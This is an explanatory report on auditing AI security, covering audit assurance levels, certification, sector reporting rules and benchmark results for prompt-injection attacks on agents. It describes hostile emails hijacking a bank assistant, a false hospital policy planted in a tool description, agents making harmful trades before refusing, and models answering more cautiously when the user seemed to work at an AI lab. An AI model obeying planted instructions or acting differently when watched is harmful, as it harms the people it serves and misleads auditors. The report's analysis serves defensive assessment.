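In January, ETSI (2026) launched TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuous conformity assessment, because it considers point-in-time audits insufficient for systems that keep changing. Automation works well for fingerprints, access lists and fixed attacks, but is less useful for finding out whether clerks read a payment before approving it.

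### Who may audit, and with what access

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, using non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Brundage works at AVERI, which works on AI auditing, and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems.

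| Level | Typical duration | Main access | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs; interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
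| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

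A high AAL doesn't mean that a system is secure, since an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Unlike AALs, RAND's security levels describe the protection itself.

At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. The bank's auditor could likewise repeat the false refusal test, which bank staff ran, by drawing a fresh sample of emails and counting the false refusals again.

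An accurate audit can mislead if readers apply its findings to systems it didn't cover. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". One example is auditing a developer's best-behaved product and assuming the others are similar. Another is examining a well-protected public service when the servers that store the model's weights are poorly protected. The bank would make the same mistake if it relied on an audit of its supplier's original model, because the bank trained its own copy further and connected it to a payment tool.

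A formal right of access may not be enough for auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports objections from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless as none. But auditors who share an office with staff may become reluctant to criticise them, and the lawyer Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo and Edwards were also wary of Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact sensitive information, although Amodei said the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

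An auditor's identity can also affect the test. In an August experiment described by Krywko, the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. This is another reason for the bank's testers to pose as ordinary customers.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without good reason, auditors assume the worst about what they could not see, as financial auditing standards allow. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and the companies those firms audit.

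Rules on who may audit are only beginning to appear. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so some auditors may start work before those standards exist.

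Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the underlying White House accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The same firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then assess them. The objection is sound, although Desai runs an audit firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

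Some US states have gone further. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes an Illinois law that requires annual independent audits of frontier developers. California has created a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors. The coalition advised legislators on some of these laws.

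### Certificates with repeated tests

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents that combines an annual audit with quarterly technical tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls, including some against prompt injection and unauthorised actions. Unlike ETSI's standard, AIUC-1 sets how often some tests must happen. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, outside experts must test an agent's use of tools at least every three months.

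Quarterly testing limits how old a result can get, but a system that changes every week could still go through about a dozen versions between tests. The vendor also chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the certificate covers the tools, model versions and data flows they will use, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

AIUC has a larger conflict of interest because it writes the framework, accredits the auditors, carries out the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost it money, because it would have to pay claims on the agents it insures. That gives AIUC a reason to certify carefully, but only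 to prevent losses it insures. For example, a patient whose diagnosis leaks may suffer harm that no policy pays for.

### Completed audits

Little is public about completed security audits of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, and that most assessments covered a single point in time. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. They also mention an outside review of the safety work for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. The two companies may have the right skills for this testing, but they are hardly independent because they compete with each other.

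More results exist for certified products. Fieldguide (2026) announced an AIUC-1 certificate for its audit software in May, and KPMG (2026) announced one for the aIQ Capture platform in August. KPMG reports more than 900 technical tests on subjects including prompt injection, false statements and content safety.

Even if all 900 had been independent hijacking attempts and none had succeeded, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.33%. Only some tested prompt injection, so the limit for that attack would be higher. Buyers should ask how many attempts of each kind the testers made and how many succeeded. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, vendors fix weaknesses that the tests reveal before the auditors issue the final report. Buyers should therefore also ask for the first results, which show how well the vendor's own checks had worked.

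### The argument that no security meter exists

Some security specialists doubt that tests like these can measure security at all. Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that maximising a benchmark score doesn't make a system secure. Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*, recommended the report and reprinted its summary. The institute's co-founder Gary McGraw, a specialist in software security, later gave a talk with the same title and abstract (McGraw (2026), in *No Security Meter for AI*).

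The institute argues first that benchmarks are poor measures even of what AI can do. Developers may train on published questions, and the institute cites Berkeley research showing that eight prominent agent benchmarks allow near-perfect scores without completing a single task. It also argues that security is an emergent property of the whole system, so a score for the model can't measure it. A model that is good at security work can also be confused with one that is itself secure, a point McGraw made in April (Fortune, 2026).

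To support its argument, the institute also compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when specialists concentrated on one common kind of flaw and on trying to break finished products. Over the following decades, they began examining code and design, and then assessing how organisations build software. One result was the Building Security In Maturity Model, which the institute describes as a de facto process standard. The institute expects a similar approach to work for AI, and recommends managing risk through good assurance processes in the meantime.

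This is a strong case against a single security score, but a weaker one against a test with a stated attacker and goal. If a hostile email makes the bank's AI assistant prepare a payment to a stranger, the bank has a weakness even if public benchmarks are flawed. Passing such a test is still much weaker evidence of security than failing it is of a weakness.

Conversely, an audit that assesses only the process can certify a weak system. The bank could train its staff, write a threat model, hire independent testers and hold regular reviews, and attackers could still achieve 24% of the attack goals against its assistant. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tells auditors to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. An auditor who confirmed that the bank had such a record but didn't read the results would miss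 the most serious finding on the sheet.

Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from other industries. They argue that trying to break a system often reveals more about its security than a checklist does, and that financial auditors' attention to procedure can make them miss larger problems. They also want auditors to examine governance and culture, which brings their position closer to McGraw's.

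Process evidence is most useful for attacks that nobody has tested. If a bank fixed its last ten reported weaknesses within a week and retested each fix, it will probably handle the eleventh well too. An auditor can check the bank's past fixes by choosing one finding from last year's report, asking for the record of the fix, and rerunning the original attack.

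## Comparing results between sectors

The audit sheet compares the bank's results with the bank's own limits. The assistant's supplier, or an insurer that covers both the bank and the hospital group, may also want to know which is better protected. Regulators already require both sectors to collect security figures, but their rules address different harms, so the figures are rarely comparable.

### What each sector already requires

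The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial companies. They must report a "major" incident in three stages, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines. A company must send the first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

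A company that takes longer than 24 hours to decide that an incident is major has four hours from that decision to report it. A bank could therefore take five days to classify an incident, report it within four hours of doing so and still meet the deadline. Auditors should record how long the classification took as well as whether the report was on time.

The reports contain most of what a supervisor needs to compare recovery between banks. The first notice includes when and how the company detected the incident. The intermediate report adds when the incident began and, if service has been restored, when that happened. The final report covers the root cause, the costs and losses, and any money recovered.

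The table compares DORA with the rules for other sectors. The entries for the US, the North American grid and the UN show the rules as of 2025.

| Sector and rule | What is measured | What counts as an incident | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU finance: DORA | Times of detection and recovery, losses, and results of staged attacks on the largest companies | A "major" incident, judged by factors such as clients affected, downtime and cost | 4 hours from classification and 24 from awareness; then 72 hours; then one month |
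| US medical devices: Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Recommended: share of known weaknesses fixed, time to fix them, time until devices in use have the fix | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| US hospitals: HIPAA, the health privacy law | Whether the hospital has assessed its risks and put safeguards in place | A breach of unsecured patient information | 60 days from discovery to notify patients; the government at the same time if at least 500 people are affected, otherwise yearly |
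| North American grid: NERC, the grid reliability body | Whether staff keep to fixed intervals, such as 35 days for checking security patches | An attack that compromises or disrupts certain grid control systems, and some failed attempts | 1 hour for a compromise, the end of the next day for an attempt |
| Road vehicles: UN Regulation 155 | Whether the carmaker has a certified security management system and has assessed and tested each vehicle type | New attacks that the carmaker's monitoring finds | At least once a year |

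None of these rules sets a maximum attack success rate. The FDA's three measures come closest to the recovery metrics an AI audit uses, but they apply to device manufacturers. A hospital AI assistant that sorts messages may not legally be a medical device, in which case the hospital group's use of those measures would be voluntary.

Counts of reported incidents are also hard to compare, because sectors have different reporting deadlines and definitions of an incident. If attackers compromise a bank, a hospital, a grid operator and a carmaker on a Monday and all four notice at once, the grid operator should have reported by Friday, and so should the bank if it classified the incident as major. The hospital has up to 60 days, and the carmaker may wait for its annual report. The grid operator also has to report some failed attacks, so a higher count in its sector may come from a wider definition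 of an incident.

### Staged attacks and control lists in finance

DORA also requires the most important financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which a hired team imitates the attackers most likely to target them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) covers systemically important banks, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and large insurers, among others. Authorities can exempt a company whose risks don't justify a test.

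The testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks, and the staff who defend those systems don't know about the test. The testers try to reach "flags", agreed objectives in the systems behind important services. If they get stuck, the few employees who manage the test can give them a "leg-up", such as information or access to an internal network. Tests must normally take place at least every three years, according to *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, though the ECB (2025) notes that it may change the frequency for the banks it supervises.

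For the bank in the running example, one flag could be getting a payment prepared by the AI assistant into an account the testers control. That would test the email filter, the assistant, the approving clerk and the monitoring together. The results would look very different from those of the 500-email test, because 12 weeks of work may end with five flags attempted and three reached. If the testers needed a leg-up for two of those three, they should report it, since an outsider might never have reached those flags without help.

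A hospital that has never had such a test may look better than a bank that has, because nobody has looked as hard for its weaknesses. An insurer comparing the two should first ask how much testing each has done.

In the US, the main recent work on AI risk in finance is guidance. The US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* promised six resources during February 2026. One is a risk management framework with 230 control objectives. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes these objectives as sorted by how far an institution has adopted AI. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop the framework, and many of its controls call for evidence that should withstand an audit, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

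Sorting the objectives by stage is sensible, but it makes percentages hard to compare, even between two banks. In a hypothetical example, a bank that has barely started with AI meets 95 of the 100 objectives that apply to it, or 95%. A bank that uses AI throughout its business meets 207 of 230, or 90%. The second bank has a lower percentage but more than twice as many controls in place. It also has more AI to protect, so neither the percentage nor the number of controls shows which bank is safer.

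### What the same success rate means in two places

Suppose hostile emails succeed 2% of the time against both the bank's assistant and the hospital group's. The bank receives 500 such emails a month and the hospital group 40, so on exposure alone the bank is at much greater risk, with an average of 10 successful attacks a month compared with 0.8 at the hospital group.

Most of that difference disappears after the next step. If the bank's clerks and payment checks stop 90% of the successful attacks, one a month gets through. The hospital group's assistant opens records without anyone's approval, so later checks might stop only 10%, leaving 0.72 a month. The bank's total falls from more than twelve times the hospital group's to about 1.4 times.

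The remaining harm also differs in kind. The bank may get its money back, but the hospital group can't undo a disclosure or the harm from a delayed urgent message.

Under-reporting also affects the inputs, because the figure of 40 hostile emails includes only those the hospital group recognised. If it recognises one in three, the true number is 120 and the remaining successes rise to about 2.2 a month, more than twice the bank's. Banks have long had strong reasons to look for fraud, and whoever loses money to a stolen payment usually complains, whereas a patient may never learn that a stranger has read their record.

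Official incident counts could even reverse the comparison. Suppose the bank is in the EU and the hospital group is in the US. A single fraudulent payment of a few thousand dollars may not count as a "major" incident under DORA, so the bank could suffer one every month and report none. If a hijacked assistant exposes 2,000 patients' records, the hospital group must promptly report it to the government because the breach passes the 500-person threshold. Anyone who compared the two using regulators' incident lists would wrongly conclude that no attacks on the bank succeed.

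### One test in fourteen domains

A common test with rules adapted to each sector might make results comparable. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt described here, with more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce, in 14 domains. For each domain, the researchers collected the relevant laws, industry rules and company policies, derived categories of harm from them, and wrote malicious goals for each category. An automatic judge checks whether the harm occurred in the simulated service, for example whether money left the account. Several of the researchers work for Virtue AI, an AI security company.

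They tested eight combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools. The table gives the success rates of indirect attacks, which plant instructions in something the agent reads or uses, against two of the eight. Developers have released newer models since these tests, so the differences between domains matter more here than the absolute rates.

| Domain | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Google's Agent Development Kit with Gemini 3 Pro |
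|---|---|---|
| Office workflow | 35.8% | 65.9% |
| Customer relationship management | 40.6% | 69.9% |
| Customer service | 23.4% | 75.1% |
| Travel | 11.7% | 84.2% |
| Coding | 56.0% | 77.9% |
| Web browsing | 4.5% | 62.2% |
| Research | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| File systems | 17.6% | 59.5% |
| Windows | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| macOS | 20.4% | 34.6% |
| Finance | 7.1% | 60.0% |
| Legal | 26.6% | 56.3% |
| Telecoms | 49.5% | 54.7% |
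| Medical | 51.7% | 49.1% |

Seven of the eight systems were more vulnerable in medicine than in finance. Claude Code was about seven times as vulnerable in medicine, while Google's agent, the one exception, was somewhat more vulnerable in finance. Several details give reason to doubt that medical AI is therefore less secure than financial AI.

What counts as harm differs between the domains. The finance goals come largely from the rules of US securities regulators and include buying 250 shares when the user asked for 25 and emptying a portfolio into the attacker's account. The medical goals include ignoring an allergy and collecting unneeded personal details, but also ordering an expensive test. In one case, Chen and colleagues added a false hospital policy to the description of a tool for ordering tests. The agent correctly diagnosed haemorrhoids but ordered an unnecessary colonoscopy and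 pelvic MRI.

These cost-related goals have a large effect on the results. With OpenAI's agent framework, GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate of 37.5% in medicine and 35.9% in finance. The medical figure is the average of eight categories. Three of them concern expensive tests, drugs and billing, with success rates of 84.6%, 86.2% and 48.2%. The other five average 16.2%, less than half the finance rate. GPT-5.4 therefore looks slightly safer in finance if an auditor counts needless scans and similar expenses as security failures, and much safer in medicine if the auditor does not. An insurer that pays for scans might reasonably count them, but the hospital group would leave those categories out because its assistant sorts messages and orders no tests.

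The definition of success has a similar effect. The judge counts an attack as successful only if the agent fully achieves the malicious goal, and many finance goals have several parts, such as placing false orders, trading, and then spreading a misleading story. In the direct attacks, where the user is the attacker, GPT-5.4 completed 30.5% of the finance goals and 54.0% of the legal ones. But agents sometimes acted before refusing. In one share-price manipulation task, an agent made six trades and then stopped with a safety warning.

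Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 took at least one harmful action in 38.1% of the failed finance attacks and 18.5% of the failed legal ones. Adding these to the successful attacks brings the share that did some harm to 57% in finance and 62.5% in law. The gap between the sectors is then less than 6 percentage points, compared with more than 23 when only successful attacks are counted. For trades and payments, which may be hard to reverse, the share of attacks that did some harm is closer to what a bank needs to know.

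The tests also differ in how closely an attack resembles the agent's normal work. Averaged over the systems tested in finance, attempts to inflate the size of a trade succeeded 40.7% of the time, while attempts to take over a whole portfolio succeeded 3.2% of the time. An agent that is already buying shares only has to get one number wrong, whereas few requests involve selling everything. In the running example, the bank's assistant already sends routine replies by itself, so an instruction to send one more email resembles its normal work and may succeed more often than at an organisation whose assistant only writes drafts.

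Attack success also depends on where the attacker can place text. During development, the attacks on an agent based on GPT-5.1, an older model, succeeded 64% of the time in law and 18% in finance when the attacker could alter only the surrounding material. In the legal tests, the attacker could plant a false memo in a case file, which a legal assistant would normally treat as reliable. In finance, the attacker mostly had to use web pages. Part of the difference between the two sectors' results therefore comes from testing with simulated filing systems in law and mostly simulated websites in finance.

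Finally, the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked against the GPT-5.1 agent, each refined over up to ten rounds. Every system therefore faces the same difficult test, but the results are a poor guide to how often an ordinary criminal's email would work. Some attacks also altered the agent's tools or stored skills, which someone who can only send an email can't do. A bank using these results should compare systems on the finance attacks that match the attacker in its own scope. That comparison is more reliable because the tasks, rules and attacks stay the same and only the system changes.

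### Expected loss

Another approach is to convert each sector's results into money:

expected monthly loss = attempts × success rate × (1 − share stopped later) × loss per remaining success

The next example uses different success rates for the two organisations. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Bank | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile attempts a month | 500 | 40 |
| Success rate | 2% | 0.5% |
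| Successful attacks | 10 | 0.2 |
| Share stopped later | 90% | 10% |
| Remaining successes | 1 | 0.18 |
| Loss from each | $4,000 | 2,000 patient records exposed |
| Expected monthly loss | $4,000 | 360 records |

The hospital group's assistant is four times as secure as the bank's, measured by success rate. Comparing their losses requires a price for each exposed record. The hospital group expects to lose $36,000 a month if that price is $100, nine times as much as the bank, but $3,600 if it is $10, slightly less than the bank. The expected losses are equal at about $11 a record.

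Testers can measure how often an attack exposes a record, but they can't measure that price, which depends on what the record contains, who reads it, and whose losses count. The hospital group might include the cost of letters, lawyers and fines. A patient who loses a job after a diagnosis leaks would give a much higher figure, most of which never appears in the hospital group's accounts. Finance has an advantage because DORA requires final reports on serious incidents to state costs and losses, so supervisors can collect real figures. They will still know less about small frauds that nobody has to report.

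The other inputs are also uncertain. If the 0.5% comes from one success in 200 independent test emails, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09% to 2.8%. At $100 a record, the hospital group's expected loss could be from $6,400 to $200,000 a month. The bank's result depends heavily on its later checks, and the auditor found no approval on record for 15% of sampled payments. If the checks stop 85% of hijacked payments instead of 90%, the bank's expected loss rises by half, to $6,000.

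Averages also don't show how often losses occur or how large each one is. The bank expects about twelve small losses a year, while the hospital group expects about two breaches, each exposing 2,000 people. The hospital group would have no breach in roughly 83% of months, so a manager who looked only at one quiet quarter could easily conclude that the problem had gone away. The hospital group may also care more about preventing one large breach than the average suggests, because it could lose a whole town's trust after a single breach.

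Expected loss is still useful if the auditor shows the steps. The report can give the bank's loss in dollars and the hospital group's in records, then state the price per record at which the two would be equal. An insurer that values a record at $50 can then see that the hospital group is the greater risk, and a reader who disagrees with that price can use another. The method works better for decisions within one organisation. If a new filter would halve the success rate of attacks on the hospital group, it would prevent the exposure of 180 records a month on average, and managers can decide whether that is worth the filter's cost without comparing the group to a bank.

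Some harms should stay out of the expected-loss calculation. An urgent message that nobody reads for a day might do no damage or might contribute to a death, and averaging those outcomes into one dollar figure would not be useful. The hospital group can set a separate limit for such messages and report failures to meet it, even when the expected loss in dollars looks small.

### A shared core of tests

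The bank and the hospital group could agree on a common set of attacks, perhaps with 50 goals that make sense for both, such as sending one person's details to another, hiding a message from staff, or forwarding mail to an outside address. Both would test under the same conditions and use the same rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. The bank would then add attacks involving payments, and the hospital group would add attacks involving diagnoses and urgent messages.

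Only the results for the core are comparable. They would help the supplier find out whether one customer's settings are weaker, and show whether an attack that works at the bank also works at the hospital group. But the core leaves out each organisation's most serious harm. A hospital group with excellent core results could still fail every test that involves an urgent message, so core results alone are not enough to decide whether an assistant is safe to deploy.

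Fifty goals are also too few for fine comparisons. If attackers reach 12 of the 50 at the bank (24%) and 7 of the 50 at the hospital group (14%), the difference is 10 percentage points, but the approximate 95% interval runs from the hospital group's rate being 5 points higher than the bank's to its being 25 points lower. At the same rates, each organisation would need about 120 goals for the interval to exclude zero. A shared core is affordable mainly if many organisations split the cost of writing it, and they would also need to keep some goals unpublished.

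Attack potential, a points score for an attacker's effort, is easier to compare between sectors than a success rate because it doesn't depend on how many attacks arrive. Two organisations can reasonably agree that no published attack email should work against either of them. They may still need different limits, because the score doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack would cause.

The most cautious remedy is to compare results only within a sector. Banks, for example, face similar criminals, handle similar payments and answer to the same supervisors. In tests by Chen and colleagues, hidden attacks on GPT-5.2 in finance succeeded 40.4% of the time with OpenAI's framework and 26.2% with OpenClaw, a difference that could help a bank choose between the two. In law, the same change of framework made almost no difference (66.2% and 65.0%), so a law firm would learn little from the finance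 result.

Comparison within a sector can make a poorly protected hospital look good if the other hospitals are worse. The supplier also can't use it to decide which customer to help first. For that, the supplier can use the shared core to compare the technical weakness across customers, then ask each customer what later checks it has and what harm it expects.

### Composite scores

Buyers often want a single number, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, provides one through RiskRubric. It rates AI models on six "pillars" and combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026), by the alliance's chief technology officer, announces a revision that would also cover AI agents and the servers that supply them with tools. The revision drops the Reputation pillar, which mixed a vendor's record with its model's behaviour, and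 adds Excessive Agency, which assesses whether a system stays within its assigned limits.

The change is reasonable, but it can reverse a ranking. The table applies the old and new weights to two invented assistants, using a plain weighted average. It leaves out the revised scheme's adjustment for the type of service.

| Pillar | Old weight | New weight | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
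| Transparency | 15% | 16% | 80 | 70 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | 80 | 70 |
| Security | 25% | 20% | 90 | 70 |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | 50 | 80 |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | 80 | 75 |
| Reputation | 5% | 0% | 90 | 60 |
| Excessive Agency | 0% | 16% | 60 | 90 |
| **Total, old weights** | | | **77.0** | **72.3** |
| **Total, new weights** | | | **74.0** | **75.6** |

Assistant A wins under the old weights and B under the new ones, although neither assistant has changed. A's privacy score of only 50 is a more serious problem for the hospital group. Under the new weights, A's 20-point lead in security adds 4 points to its total, which nearly cancels the 4.8 points it loses for being 30 points worse on privacy, but a patient whose record leaks gets no benefit from A's strength in other areas.

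The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases its risk scores on impact, likelihood and attack success rates. The price problem from the bank and hospital example is therefore inside the score, where a buyer is less likely to notice it. Every buyer sees the same public rating for a model, whether a leak would expose newsletter subscriptions or cancer diagnoses.

The revised scheme adds a confidence index based on how many different scanners, or testing systems, contributed to a score. Catteddu expects this to reduce blind spots, and it should help if the scanners use different methods. But three scanners that all send short jailbreaks would raise the index without testing whether a hostile email can hijack an agent. Buyers should ask what the scanners tested as well as how many there were. An auditor could check this, because RiskRubric requires scanner operators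 to keep their raw test material for audit.

*Risk Scoring*, a method from the testing company Promptfoo, includes a component for how easily a person could carry out an attack. This component is a base value multiplied by 0.8 + 0.2 × success rate. For an attack of medium difficulty, which has a base of 1 point, a success rate of 0.5% gives 0.801 points and a success rate of 100% gives 1 point. Promptfoo chose this formula so that an easy attack keeps most of its weight even if it rarely works. That may suit a company deciding what to fix, but an auditor couldn't use this component to see whether a fix had made the attack work less often.

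F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks models by how well they resist common jailbreaks and prompt injections. In November 2026 the top ten models scored between 89.15 and 98.00, with those in third to ninth place within 1.6 points of each other. Like the MLCommons benchmark, the index concerns harmful or forbidden output, so it is of little use to a bank mainly worried about a hijacked assistant.

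A composite score can help a buyer reduce a list of fifty models to five. After that, the hospital group should look at the separate results and set a minimum for each one it can't compromise on. If it requires at least 70 for privacy, it rejects Assistant A under either set of weights. The bank, to which A's security score matters more, might still choose A, provided that A makes no unauthorised payments in the bank's own tests despite its weaker score for staying within its limits.
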